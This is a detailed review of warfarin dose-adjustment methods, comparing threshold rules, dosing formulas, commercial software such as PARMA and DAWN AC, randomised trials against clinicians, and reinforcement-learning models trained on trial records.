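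The formula, read in reverse, implies that a 10% rise in dose multiplies the INR by about 1.25, and a 20% rise multiplies it by about 1.56. Because the whole range from 2.0 to 3.0 spans a factor of only 1.5, a 20% step can take a patient from the bottom of the range to just above the top. If the low result was a temporary dip, the next test will lead to a dose cut and the INR will swing back down. The formula also confirms the suspicion about the patient in the example, since a 7% rise should have taken the INR from 1.7 to about 2.0, not to 3.4.

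A cautious dose increase can also be too small. By the same formula, a 15% increase takes an INR of 1.4 to just under 2.0, so the patient would still be slightly under-treated at the next test. A larger increase may be better for someone with a mechanical valve. Rasmussen and colleagues also tested a rule from Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen, which makes much larger changes at low INRs. Below the range, it multiplies the dose by 2.3 − 1.3 × (INR ÷ lower limit), with the multiplier capped at 1.5. Above the range, it multiplies the dose by 0.3 + 0.67 × (upper limit ÷ INR). The next table compares the three methods for a range of 2.0 to 3.0, a target of 2.5 and tests 14 days apart.

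| INR | Threshold rules | Frederiksberg rule | Modified Hillingdon formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +15% | +39%, plus one double dose | +26% |
| 1.7 | +10% | +20% | +17% |
| 2.1 | No change | No change | +8% |
| 2.9 | No change | No change | −7% |
| 3.4 | −10% | −11% | −14% |
| 4.5 | One day without, then −10% | One day without, then −25% | −27% |

Algorithms suggest dose increases ranging from 15% to 39% for the same patient with an INR of 1.4. The Hillingdon formula changes the dose even when the INR is well within the target range, because it aims for a single INR value.

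Rasmussen and colleagues randomly assigned 54 patients to one of the two formulas or to doctors who dosed without a computer, but the trial was too small to show which approach is best. Patients spent a median of 23% of the time above the range with the Hillingdon formula, 13% with the Frederiksberg rule and 7% with the doctors. This fits the idea that large dose changes overshoot, but the size of the changes cannot alone explain the figures, because the Frederiksberg rule makes the largest changes at low INRs and its patients spent less time above the range than the Hillingdon group.

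### When one abnormal result calls for no change

The threshold rules call for a 10% dose cut at an INR of 3.1, even if the patient's last ten results were all close to 2.5. This is their main weakness, because a result just outside the range may be due to chance. In a Danish doctoral thesis, Nielsen compared periods in which patients had the same intake of warfarin and vitamin K. Their INRs still varied, which limits how well any formula can predict the next result.

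The blood test also adds some uncertainty. When Rasmussen and colleagues measured patients' INRs on the same day with a finger-prick meter and in a hospital laboratory, more than 94% of the paired results were within 0.5 of each other. That agreement is close enough for most dosing decisions, but not to reliably distinguish an INR of 3.1 from one of 2.9.

Suppose the patient's INR has really settled at 2.6 and the 3.1 was due to chance. By the Hillingdon formula, a 10% cut will lower the INR to about 2.1. If chance variation then gives a result of 1.9, the rules call for a 10% rise. The dose has been cut and raised unnecessarily, even though every decision followed the table.

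One solution is to check earlier results before changing the dose. *Guiding warfarin self-management in children* (Jones, Hislop and colleagues, 2023) describes a dosing chart from an Australian children's hospital that does this. The user looks up how stable the recent INRs have been before looking up the dose, so the same INR can lead to a dose change in one child but not in another.

Leaving the dose unchanged after an abnormal result is risky because the INR may really be drifting. It is therefore safest with an early repeat test, and it makes sense only for small deviations. An INR of 1.4 in a patient with a mechanical valve is far below the range, and few clinicians would want to wait.

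### The date of the next test

The children's chart sets the date of the next test as well as the dose, while the threshold rules give only a dose. If the INR is in range and nothing else about the child has changed, the next test is in two weeks. After two consecutive results in range, the interval increases to four weeks. A new interacting drug shortens the interval. For example, UW Health's protocol calls for an INR every seven days after a patient starts amiodarone or rifampicin.

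Jones and colleagues compared the chart with decisions that specialists had already made for 39 children. The dose matched in 81% of 517 decisions, but the test date matched in only 30% of 441, and in 59% the clinician had chosen an earlier date. They suggest that the clinicians may have been cautious, or may have known things about the children that the chart left out. Nobody recorded whether the earlier tests led to better doses, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

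Testing more often is not always safer. Jones and colleagues warn that very frequent tests can give a distorted picture of how stable a patient is, because the INR lags behind the dose. The best date for the next test depends on how long the last dose change takes to work and how much the clinic trusts the new dose.

### Programs that leave some cases to staff

Dosing programs follow the same steps, but they also use the patient's history, make finer adjustments and give advice only under certain conditions. AuriculA, Sweden's national quality registry for anticoagulant treatment, includes an algorithm that suggests keeping the weekly dose or raising or lowering it by 5, 10 or 15%. The largest step is the same as in the threshold rules, while the 5% step allows a smaller change in response to small deviations. A 5% rise on a weekly dose of 35 mg is 1.75 mg, less than half a 5 mg tablet, so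 steps this small are of little use without smaller tablets.

According to *Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* (2012), which covers 53,779 patients at 125 centres, the program makes a suggestion only "if certain criteria are met". The study's summary does not list the criteria or give the INR limits for each of the seven suggestions. Results were worse when only two previous INRs were available instead of three, both for the program's doses and for doses that staff had changed by hand. This may be because patients with a short record are harder to dose, rather than because the algorithm needs three results to work well.

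PARMA, a program Italian haematologists first developed in 1985, has a more detailed public description. It starts by checking the patient's last three tests. If the INR and dose have been stable and the new INR is well within the range, PARMA suggests the same dose again. If the patient has had too few tests, a recent break in treatment or large swings in the INR, it makes no suggestion and the doctor sets the dose.

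Patients between these extremes go through further checks, such as whether the INR has more than doubled or fallen by more than half. For those who pass, PARMA calculates a new dose in three steps:

1. It sets a narrow target of 10% either side of the middle of the range. For a range of 2.0 to 3.0, this is 2.25 to 2.75.
2. It estimates the dose change that would bring the INR into this target, from more than 25,000 earlier tests at the hospital in Parma. The estimate differs between patients on low and high weekly doses.
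3. It corrects the result for the direction in which the last two INRs were moving.

The third step distinguishes patients whom the threshold rules treat alike. A patient whose INR has risen from 1.5 to 1.9 needs a smaller dose increase than one whose INR has fallen from 2.4 to 1.9. PARMA also suggests a date for the next test, one to five weeks ahead, and makes it earlier if the INR is unstable or close to the edge of the range.

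Even this description does not define how large a swing has to be before PARMA stops suggesting doses. Two of the printed criteria also conflict. Under one, patients whose INR is more than 25% outside the range go on to the further checks, but one of those checks rules out anyone more than 10% outside it. The patient in the worked example has an INR of 1.7, which is 15% below the range, so it is unclear whether PARMA would suggest a dose.

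INRstar's conditions are simpler. The manual reserves its maintenance algorithms for patients who have had at least two INRs in range with seven days between tests, and warns that using them on less stable patients could cause serious injury or death. The user must confirm that an algorithm is suitable before switching a patient to it. The program offers two maintenance algorithms. INRstar's *Maintenance Dosing Algorithms* reports that the vast majority of clinics choose the Coventry algorithm. The older Hillingdon algorithm remains for the few patients whose INR responds too strongly to small changes.

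DAWN AC is one of the most widely used programs, but less public information is available about how it works. North Central London ICB's *Dosing a Patient in DAWN AC* (2015), a guide for National Health Service staff, explains how to enter an INR, acknowledge warnings, record missed appointments and schedule the next test, but does not give enough detail to check the program's calculations. The summary of the program's largest trial, *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, Keown and colleagues, 2009), reports that the program gave no dose on 5.7% of occasions, but does not describe what those occasions had in common.

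A simple dosing rule may work nearly as well as software. *Randomised comparison of a simple warfarin dosing algorithm versus a computerised anticoagulation* (Nieuwlaat, Hubers and colleagues, 2012), a trial at a Canadian clinic, found similar INR control with the DAWN AC software and with the clinic's own one-step rule. Staff received and followed a suggestion on 91% of occasions with DAWN AC and 90% with the rule. The remaining occasions include both those with no suggestion and those when staff overrode one, so neither rate can be worked out from these figures.

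### A program that suggests a dose every time

INR Online, a web-based program from New Zealand, gives a dose each time staff enter an INR. Harper, Harper and Hill (2014), in *An audit of anticoagulant management to assess anticoagulant control using decision support*, explain that the program estimates each patient's "optimum" dose, the one that would hold the INR steady if nothing else changed. The program changes the dose when the INR leaves the range and goes back to the optimum dose when the INR returns. It also estimates how sensitive the patient is to warfarin and how stable the INR has been, and updates all three estimates over time.

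Under the threshold rules, an INR of 1.7 raises the example patient's dose to 37.5 mg, and the patient stays on that dose if the next INR is in range. INR Online would instead return the patient to about 35 mg. Returning to the old dose is correct if missed tablets caused the low INR. But if the cause is lasting, such as a new long-term medicine, the old dose is now too low, and the patient depends on the program to raise its estimate of the optimum dose quickly enough.

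INR Online requires answers to questions about bleeding, missed tablets, new medicines and hospital admissions before it gives a dose. The default answer to each is "no", so a hurried user can click past them. *The quality of pharmacist-led community warfarin management across 2 provinces in Canada* describes the same questions in Canadian clinics, where the program uses the stored information to calculate a dose and a test date. Neither account explains how a "yes" changes the dose. The median interval between tests in New Zealand was about 14 days.

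Harper and colleagues give no formula for the optimum dose, the sensitivity or the stability, so nobody could rebuild the program from their description or check a suggestion by hand. As evidence of its accuracy, they report that in about 57,000 cases where staff gave the suggested dose, the average next INR was within 0.2 of the target for starting INRs from 1.5 to 4. This suggests the program has no strong tendency to dose too high or too low in this range. It does not show that individual doses were accurate, since results of 1.5 and 3.5 would also average out to a target of 2.5. The missing formulas matter more because two of the audit's three authors are directors of the company behind the program.

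## Testing dosing software against medical staff

The audit of INR Online shows the average next INR, but not what it would have been if nurses or doctors had chosen the doses alone. To find that out, researchers have to assign patients at random to one method or the other, as several teams have done since the 1990s. Most measured time in therapeutic range (TTR), and only one trial was large enough to provide much evidence about bleeding and clots.

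### Poller's two trials

*Multicenter randomized study of computerized anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, 1998) reports a trial at five European centres that specialised in anticoagulants but had never used dosing software. A program chose the doses and visit dates for 137 patients, and experienced staff dosed another 148. Patients spent 63.3% of days in the target range with the program and 53.2% with the staff, a difference that would come to about 37 days over a year.

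Individual results varied widely (the standard deviation was about 28 points in each group), so the size of the gain is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 17 points. The gain was statistically significant in patients already settled on treatment (p = 0.02), but not quite in those still being stabilised (p = 0.06). These p-values are too close to suggest that the program works better for one group. The trial did not establish whether better INR control led to fewer strokes and bleeds.

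*An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, Keown and colleagues, 2008) compared two commercial programs, PARMA 5 and DAWN AC, with experienced staff at 32 centres in 13 countries. The centres randomly assigned 6,716 patients to computer-assisted dosing and 6,503 to dosing by staff alone. Healio's *Computer programs reliable when assigning anticoagulants* (2008) reports that the investigators excluded 167 patients with incomplete records. This left 13,052 patients, with 18,617 patient-years of treatment.

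The computer group had 513 clinical events (bleeds and clots), 7.6% fewer than the 555 in the staff group, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.1). If both groups had equal follow-up, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of events would run from about 0.82 to 1.04. The software is therefore unlikely to cause a large increase in harm, and it may have a modest benefit or none.

INR control was slightly better with the software (65.9%) than with medical staff (64.7%), according to Medical Xpress' *Computers as safe as medical experts for prescribing blood thinning drugs* (2008). Medical Xpress describes these figures as shares of tests, while Healio describes the 1.2-point gain as time in range. The improvement in time in range was statistically significant (P < 0.001), but mainly because the trial was large. For one patient, 1.2 points means about four more days in range each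 year.

### The result in patients with clots

Clinical events differed significantly only among the 3,209 patients who took an anticoagulant for a clot in a deep vein or the lungs. They had 6.1 events per 100 patient-years with the software and 9.1 with staff alone, a difference of one event for every 33 patients treated for a year.

Poller and colleagues' summary gives this reduction as 24%, or 37 events, while Healio reports an adjusted ratio of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.85), a reduction of 33%. Both figures can be right because the computer group had more follow-up, so its event rate was lower by a larger percentage than its event count. If 37 events are 24% of the staff group's total, that group had about 154 events and the computer group about 117. At the published rates, these totals correspond to about 1,700 patient-years for the staff group and 1,900 for the computer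 group.

The computer group had 42 fewer events overall, and patients with clots accounted for 37 of that difference. The remaining difference of five events was among the other 9,843 patients, who had atrial fibrillation, mechanical heart valves or other conditions. The trial provides no evidence that software prevents harm in people with mechanical valves, the group least able to switch to another drug.

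Chance is unlikely to explain the result in clot patients (P = 0.001), even though the investigators looked at several groups. But it is hard to see how such a small improvement in INR control could prevent a third of all events. Many of these patients may have been in their first months of treatment, when bleeding and new clots are more common and better dosing could prevent more of them. A second trial would have to repeat the finding before anyone could rely on it.

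### One trial in three papers

Two more papers each report the results for one of the programs. *A multicentre randomised clinical endpoint study of PARMA 5* (Poller, Keown and colleagues, 2008) covers 10,421 patients at 19 centres, and *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* covers 2,631 patients at 13 centres. Their combined totals, 13,052 patients and 32 centres, match those of the 2008 trial. The two papers report separate parts of that trial, so counting all three papers as separate trials would count every patient twice.

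With DAWN AC, time in range rose from 63.4% to 66.8%, and clinical events were almost identical in the two groups. With PARMA 5, events did not fall significantly overall, but they did in 2,542 patients with clots (P = 0.005). The result in clot patients does not independently confirm the main trial's finding, because they made up 79% of that trial's clot patients.

The PARMA 5 paper's summary reports a significant gain in time in range but gives no figure. Since the gain was 1.2 points overall and 3.4 points with DAWN AC, it must have been about 0.6 or 0.7 points with PARMA 5. Each centre used only one of the two programs, so the larger gain with DAWN AC could be due to differences between the centres or their patients rather than to the program itself.

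### Trials that found little or no difference

In a Danish trial by Rasmussen and colleagues, median time in range was 49% with the Hillingdon formula, 55% with the Frederiksberg rule and 55% with hospital doctors. The investigators calculated that 14 patients per group gave them only a 50% chance of detecting the rise they had hoped for, from 50% to 80%. They concluded that the software was at least as efficient as the doctors, but the trial was too small to establish this.

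Patients in the two computer groups reached the therapeutic range sooner, after a median of 8 days compared with 14 for the doctors' patients (p = 0.04). The maintenance formulas cannot explain the difference, because both computer groups followed the same starting-dose algorithm until the formulas took over on day 12 or 15. Testing also differed, as the computer used results from a finger-prick meter and the doctors used hospital laboratory results.

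A Swiss trial also looked at the start of treatment, using phenprocoumon, a relative of warfarin. In *Randomised trial of a clinical dosing algorithm to start anticoagulation with phenprocoumon* (2012), Caduff Good, Nobel and colleagues randomly assigned 301 hospital patients to one of two computer-assisted algorithms or to trained physicians. Patients reached a therapeutic INR after a median of 7 days with either algorithm and 6 days with the physicians. INRs above 4 within ten days were about equally common (3.8% and 1.9% with the algorithms, 4.3% with the physicians).

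Within 30 days, none of the patients dosed by the first algorithm had bled, compared with 1.9% of those dosed by the second and 5.4% of those dosed by physicians (p = 0.06). Seven patients bled in total, too few to show that the algorithms are safer. Caduff Good and colleagues conclude that both algorithms are safe but no better than trained physicians.

*Using a personalized decision support algorithm for dosing in warfarin treatment* (Nielsen, Lundbye-Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested dosing software against patients in Aalborg, Denmark, who already measured their own INR and adjusted their own dose. For three months, a website suggested each patient's weekly dose using a model that adapted to that patient's earlier doses and INRs. For another three months, it suggested the previous week's dose again. Patients did not know which kind of suggestion they were getting, and they could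 change it. If the model's suggestion would have changed the dose by more than 20%, the website withheld it and told the patient to telephone the clinic.

The 191 patients' INR was in range 81.6% of the time with the model and 80.9% without it. The confidence interval for the difference was −2.9 to 4.3 points, so the model could have slightly increased or slightly reduced time in range. The INR also fluctuated more from test to test with the model, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Patients contributed an average of 80 days of data with the model and 61 without it. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to randomising patients in blocks, but each patient was supposed to spend three months under each condition.

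These patients had little room to improve. They had been trained not to react to every result outside the range, so they already avoided the overcorrection that makes INRs swing. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the model is not worth pursuing for such patients and suggest testing it in general practice, where INR control is often poorer. They regard their trial as evidence that this would be safe, but that evidence is limited because the people who checked each suggestion in Aalborg were unusually well trained and could easily reach the clinic.

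### Systematic reviews

Epistemonikos, a database of health research, lists five systematic reviews that include the 2008 trial. Pooling trials can make an estimate more precise, but in this field the result depends heavily on one study, because 94% of the 13,883 patients in the five trials described so far took part in the 2008 trial. A pooled figure for clinical events would mostly repeat that trial's result, and a reviewer who also added the separate PARMA 5 and DAWN AC papers would count it twice.

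Pooling the results would also combine programs that did different tasks, so the average would not describe any one of them. The Swiss algorithms calculated first doses, the Aalborg model gave dosing advice to trained patients, and the programs in the 2008 trial mainly adjusted doses over months or years.

### A simple rule against commercial software

If software improves INR control, the reason could be its detailed calculations or that it applies the same procedure every time. The trial by Nieuwlaat and colleagues helps separate these explanations. An anticoagulation clinic that was introducing DAWN AC randomly assigned 541 patients to the software and 527 to the one-step rule its staff already used. Median follow-up was 159 days.

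Patients spent 71.0% of the time in range with the software and 71.9% with the rule. The team had decided in advance to count the software as no worse if it fell short by less than 4.5 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.4 points in the software's favour to 4.1 points in the rule's, so the software met that standard.

DAWN AC outperformed experienced staff by 3.4 points in Poller's trial, but in this trial it did no better than a rule that needs no computer. The comparison is indirect because the two trials had different patients and staff, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from dosing consistently, and that a clinic that can't afford commercial software could get most of that benefit from a printed table. Software can also help a busy clinic keep records and book tests.

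### What the RE-LY records show about consistent dosing

RE-LY, the trial of dabigatran against warfarin, allowed a much larger study of consistency. Its investigators gave clinicians the threshold rules described in the previous section. Van Spall and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice is responsible for differences*, later compared the doses clinicians gave with those the rules would have recommended, using the records of 6,022 warfarin patients at 912 centres in 44 countries.

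A dose counted as algorithm-consistent if it was within 5% of the recommended one, according to Cardiovascular Business. Van Spall and colleagues estimated how well a centre's share of consistent doses predicted its patients' time in range. They used multilevel regression, which groups patients within centres and centres within countries, to allow for differences in patients, centres and countries.

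Each 10% increase in a centre's consistency was associated with 6.12 percentage points more time in range (95% confidence interval 5.65 to 6.59). It was also associated with an 8% lower rate of stroke, other embolism or major bleeding (hazard ratio 0.92, 0.85 to 1.00), though the confidence interval only just excluded a rise. Consistency accounted for 87% of the variation in time in range between centres and 55% of the variation between countries. Patient characteristics explained a further 1% and 20%, respectively.

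None of this proves that following the rules caused the better control. Van Spall and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians had used the rules at all, and nobody had randomly assigned centres to high or low consistency. Petch and colleagues later used algorithm-consistent dosing to assess their learned model, and that assessment has the same limitation.

There is a further problem in how the measure works. When an INR is in range, the rules say to leave the dose alone, which most clinicians would do anyway. Patients who are easy to control therefore make their clinicians look consistent. Suppose that clinicians at two centres behave identically, matching the rules at 90% of tests in range and 50% of tests out of range. If the first centre's patients are in range at 75% of tests, its consistency is:

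0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

If the second centre has more difficult patients, who are in range at only 50% of tests, its consistency is:

0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 50% = 70%

The first centre has higher consistency and better INR control, although its clinicians dose no better. Statistical adjustment removes this effect only if the recorded patient data predict whose INR will be stable. Missed tablets and changes in diet can matter a great deal but are hard to record.

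Another possible explanation is that well-run centres do everything better, so their patients have fewer strokes for reasons unrelated to warfarin dosing. Adam Rose, a doctor who studies the quality of anticoagulant care, argued against this in an editorial that Cardiovascular Business summarises. *Efficacy and safety of dabigatran compared with warfarin* (2010) reports that the RE-LY trial randomly assigned 18,113 patients at 951 sites to dabigatran or warfarin. The same centres therefore also treated patients on dabigatran, which needed no INR tests. Rose reasoned that if better general care were the cause, patients on dabigatran at the more consistent centres would also have had fewer strokes and bleeds.

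Rose's argument is good evidence that INR control itself affects strokes and bleeds, but weaker evidence that following the rules improves INR control. A patient whose diet makes warfarin hard to manage could still do well on dabigatran, so the comparison does not rule out that the more consistent centres simply had patients whose warfarin was easier to manage.

The randomised trials are better evidence of cause, and they suggest smaller effects. In Poller's large trial, software that applied a fixed procedure improved time in range by 1.2 points, far less than the 6 points associated with a 10% rise in consistency. Some of this gap is expected because staff at experienced centres probably dosed consistently before they had software. Van Spall and colleagues caution that their study cannot identify the best rule, especially for INRs just outside the range. Rose added that doctors should be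 able to override whichever algorithm they use.

### Whom the software competed with

The next table shows time in range in the trials that reported it, with the dosing that each program had to beat.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | TTR in comparison group | TTR with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poller 1998 | 285 | Staff at specialist centres | 53.2% | 63.3% |
| Poller and colleagues 2008 | 13,052 | Staff at experienced centres | 64.7% | 65.9% |
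| Rasmussen and colleagues | 54 | Hospital doctors | 55% | 49% and 55% |
| Nieuwlaat and colleagues | 1,068 | Simple rule | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 191 | Trained patients | 80.9% | 81.6% |

The software did much better than staff only in the 1998 trial, where the staff did worse than in the other trials. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that patients on warfarin average 56% of their time in range in retrospective studies and 65% in randomised trials. The specialists in the 1998 trial scored slightly below the retrospective average. In the 2008 trial, the staff were about average for a randomised trial, and the software did only slightly better.

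This pattern suggests that software helps most where dosing is poor. Nigel Key, a doctor whom Healio asked to comment on the 2008 trial, made a similar point about the United States, where more practitioners with less experience choose the doses. He was impressed that the programs had matched clinicians who were as good at dosing as anyone gets. But none of the trials in the table compared software with ordinary dosing by general practitioners. Software would probably help more there, but this is an extrapolation, and less experienced staff may also be less likely to notice a bad suggestion.

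### What the computer groups received

In every trial in the table, people were still involved in dosing the computer group. When DAWN AC produced no dose, for example, staff had to choose one. The Aalborg patients took doses that differed from the model's suggestion by more than 15% in an average of 15% of cases, compared with 6% when the website repeated the previous week's dose.

The trials tested computer-assisted dosing, in which clinicians checked the doses, so they do not establish how the programs would perform unchecked. In 2008, Poller told Healio that technology should replace physicians in choosing anticoagulant doses, provided a good, validated program was available. His trial supports letting a program make the first suggestion, but it did not test removing the clinician, whose checks may have prevented some adverse events.

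A program may also help in ways unrelated to its dose calculations, for example by displaying a patient's past INRs clearly. An earlier trial of PARMA at five Italian clinics accounted for this by giving both groups the same computer records but switching off the dose suggestions for one group. Among 916 patients on long-term treatment, time in range was 71.2% with suggestions and 68.2% without. Most of the gain came from less time below the range, which is consistent with doctors tending to be too cautious about raising the dose.

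That 3-point difference is the most direct estimate of what the suggestions themselves contribute, but it is less certain than the reported p < 0.001 implies. The test treated each day of treatment as a separate observation, although a patient's INR on one day is closely related to their INR the day before. The trial's 775 patient-years therefore contained much less independent information than the test assumed. If patients varied as much as they did in the other trials, comparing patients instead of days would put the result close to the usual threshold for significance.

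In the Italian trial, the same doctors treated both groups. If they picked up dosing habits from the software and used them for the other patients, the trial would understate the software's effect. The same could have happened in the 2008 trial, where both groups attended the same centres.

### Time in range as a substitute for strokes and bleeds

Most of these trials measured time in range because strokes and serious bleeds are too rare to count in a small study. Van Spall and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the problem. If 6.12 more points of time in range go with 8% fewer strokes, embolisms and major bleeds, the gains in the trials would correspond to these reductions:

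| Gain in time in range | Expected fall in events |
|---|---|
| 1.2 points (2008 trial, both programs) | 1.6% |
| 3.4 points (DAWN AC alone) | 4.5% |
| 10.1 points (1998 trial) | 13% |

A trial would need about 15,000 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 4.5%, according to the standard sample-size formula. The 2008 trial, the largest in the field, recorded 1,068, which is far too few to show a benefit even if the improvement in INR control did prevent some strokes and bleeds.

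The conversion works only if time in range captures the software's effect on events, and the 2008 trial gives some reason to doubt that it does. DAWN AC increased time in range more than PARMA 5 did, but events barely changed, whereas PARMA 5's clot patients had significantly fewer events. The DAWN AC part of the trial was small, so chance may explain the mismatch. Still, events fell by a third among all the trial's clot patients, about 20 times the drop expected from a 1.2-point gain in time in range. Either the software helped those patients in a way that time in range does not measure, or the result overstates the benefit.

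Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which time in range correlated poorly with clinical events, and a study of 40,404 patients in which INR variability helped predict harm even after allowing for time in range. Measuring variability was also useful in their own trial, where the model and the patients did equally well on time in range but the INR was less steady with the model.

The value of a gain in time in range may also depend on the starting point. In *Homing In on Oral Anticoagulation Performance Measures* (Cardiovascular Business), Connolly and colleagues propose that centres take corrective action when their average is below 65%, because below some threshold the benefit of treatment shrinks or disappears. The software in the 2008 trial moved the average from just below 65% to just above it, but a patient would hardly notice four extra days a year in range. A threshold is more useful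 for finding clinics with serious problems than for judging small differences between dosing methods.

In the same article, Rose favours time in range as a measure of a clinic's quality because it is easy to calculate, varies between clinics and is strongly linked to strokes, clots and bleeding. He cautions that clinics with sicker patients will look worse unless the comparison adjusts for differences in how sick patients are. Random assignment addresses this problem within a trial, but the problem remains when a clinic compares its results after buying software with another clinic's.

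## Dosing models learned from patient records

Experts wrote the rules behind most of the programs in those trials. Learned models rely instead on patient records, which may contain patterns too complicated for a table of thresholds. Most learned models predict one number, either the dose a patient needs or the next INR. A few learn a strategy for a whole course of treatment, which bases each dose change on its likely later effects.

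### Training a model on the doses that doctors gave

Petch and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to the best results over time. Because nobody can let a program experiment on patients, theirs learned from the records of 22,502 patients treated with warfarin in three trials. The team held back the records of a fourth trial, RE-LY, for testing.

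At each visit, the model receives the patient's recent INRs and warfarin doses and chooses one of seven actions: keep the weekly dose the same, or raise or lower it by up to 10%, by 10–20% or by more than 20%. Because the model recommends a range, the clinician still has to choose the exact dose. If it recommends an increase of more than 20%, for example, the clinician could raise the dose by 25% or by 50%.

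The reward is one point for each day the INR is between 2.0 and 3.0, using Rosendaal's straight line to estimate the INR between tests. In the earlier example, where the INR rises from 1.8 to 2.6 over 20 days, the dose change at the start would receive 15 points if all days counted equally. But later days count slightly less than earlier ones. If each day counted 1% less than the day before, the total would be about 13.

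Standard reinforcement learning assumes equal gaps between decisions, but one patient may return after a week and another after two months. Petch and colleagues therefore divided each gap into days. If a doctor raises the dose on day 5 and next sees the patient on day 10, the model treats this as one increase followed by four days of "no change" and credits the increase with the points from the whole period.

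Points up to the next visit are not enough to judge a dose change. A large increase might bring a low INR into range within days but take it to 3.4 by the next visit. The model therefore also takes into account how well placed the patient is at that visit. In simplified form:

value of a dose change = points until the next visit + γⁿ × value of the best change at that visit

Here n is the number of days until the next visit, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count less. A neural network learns to estimate these values from the records, and the model recommends the action with the highest value.

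The records cannot support an estimate for every action. For example, hardly any doctor cuts the dose sharply when the INR is 1.4, so there is little evidence of what would happen next. The network still assigns a value to a sharp cut, and if that value is too high by mistake, the model will recommend the cut. To prevent this, Petch and colleagues added a second network that learns which actions doctors took in similar situations, and the model chooses only among those. This makes the advice safer, but the model cannot recommend a dose change that doctors never tried.

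### What the model recommends

The trained model rarely keeps the dose unchanged when the INR is out of range. Below an INR of 1.5, it recommended a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases, while doctors had raised the dose by that much in 36% and the threshold rules never do so. Above 3.5, it recommended a change of more than 20% in 20% of cases, while doctors had cut the dose by that much in 28%. Petch and colleagues call the model more aggressive than both doctors and the threshold rules, which is only partly true at high INRs.

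Some of the large dose changes in the records came from doctors stopping warfarin because of an extreme INR or emergency surgery and later restarting it, which looks in the data like a very large cut followed by a very large increase. Petch and colleagues found these episodes when they checked why doctors, and later the model, sometimes seemed to change the dose in the wrong direction. The model learned from these episodes, which may account for part of its preference for large changes.

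### Results on the RE-LY records

Petch and colleagues tested the model by applying Van Spall's method to 5,730 warfarin patients from RE-LY, once with the doses the model recommended and once with the doses from the threshold rules.

| Result | Learned model | Threshold rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time in range for each 10% rise in a centre's consistency | 6.78 points (6.29 to 7.28) | 6.10 points (5.67 to 6.54) |
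| Share of the variation in centres' time in range that consistency accounts for | 56% | 53% |
| Hazard ratio for stroke, other embolism or major bleeding, for each 10% rise | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |

The learned model does slightly better on time in range, but a 10% rise in consistency may be a bigger step for one algorithm than for the other. Suppose the best and worst centres differ by 20 points of time in range. If their consistency with one algorithm ranges from 60% to 80%, each 10% rise goes with 10 points. If their consistency with another ranges from 50% to 90%, each 10% rise goes with only 5, even though both algorithms separate good centres from bad ones equally well. The second row of the table avoids this problem and shows a gap of 3 percentage points.

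The paper gives two confidence intervals for the model's hazard ratio, 0.81 to 1.00 in the abstract and 0.81 to 0.98 in the main text and results table. The second is almost certainly right, because a ratio of 0.89 with the reported p-value of 0.015 implies that interval, whereas an upper limit of 1.00 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.05. Fülöp and colleagues repeat the abstract's interval in their review.

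To check whether better general care could explain the fall in events, Petch and colleagues looked at patients taking dabigatran, much as Adam Rose had done in his argument about the threshold rules. Among 9,467 such patients in RE-LY, the hazard ratio for each 10% rise in a centre's consistency was 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02). Petch and colleagues conclude that there was no association.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the estimate for dabigatran patients also points towards fewer events and its interval overlaps the one for warfarin patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the ratios. General quality of care could still explain part of the result.

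Petch and colleagues also trained a second model that used age, weight, ethnicity, other medicines and medical history. It did no better. Each 10% rise in consistency was associated with 6.49 more points of time in range, compared with 6.78 for the model that used only INRs and doses. They suspect that the larger model learned chance patterns in the first three trials that did not hold in the fourth. Another likely reason is that the current dose already reflects many of the added facts, as it does for the threshold rules.

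Petch and colleagues call the model's improvement over the rules relatively small and stress how effective a simple, readable rule can be. They have put the model online for demonstration, but want it tested in a randomised trial before anyone uses it in routine care.

### Why matching the doctor's dose proves little

Most studies of learned models compare the model's predicted dose with the dose the patient received. They usually report the average error in milligrams or the share of predictions within 20% of the received dose. A close match shows that the model can reproduce what doctors do, but not that it doses better than they do.

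If a predicted dose counts as accurate whenever it is within 20% of the prescribed dose, a model can lose marks for suggesting a better dose than the doctor did. Suppose a doctor prescribes 4 mg a day and the patient's INR climbs to 3.6, when 3 mg would have kept it in range. Any prediction between 3.2 and 4.8 mg counts as accurate, so a model that suggests 3 mg scores worse than one that repeats the doctor's mistake. A model that matched every prescribed dose would get a perfect score.

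Fülöp and colleagues report that a model by Ji and colleagues came within 20% of the target dose in 98.55% of cases, one of the highest scores in the field. The model used the same kind of reinforcement learning as Petch's, with the restriction to doctors' past actions set at a threshold of 0.8. In the usual version of the method, this admits only actions at least 80% as likely as the doctors' most common choice, so the model will naturally agree with doctors.

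Some researchers include only patients whose dose had settled. A settled dose is a fairer target, but this choice leaves out the patients who are hardest to dose, as in the tests of starting-dose formulas. The 20% margin is also generous. By the modified Hillingdon formula, with tests two weeks apart, a dose 20% too high would raise the INR from 2.5 to about 3.9, well above the usual range.

*Machine learning models to predict the warfarin discharge dosage using clinical information* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared four models with physicians at a hospital in Seoul. The models used information from patients' first two days in hospital to predict their warfarin dose at discharge. Among 634 patients set aside for testing, the models' average error was 0.9 to 1.0 mg a day, while the physicians' was 1.3 mg.

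The study scored the first dose physicians prescribed as a prediction of the last one, but the physicians were not trying to predict it. Choi and colleagues themselves explain that doctors may start with 5 mg or more to reach the therapeutic range quickly, or with 1–2 mg if the risk of bleeding is high.

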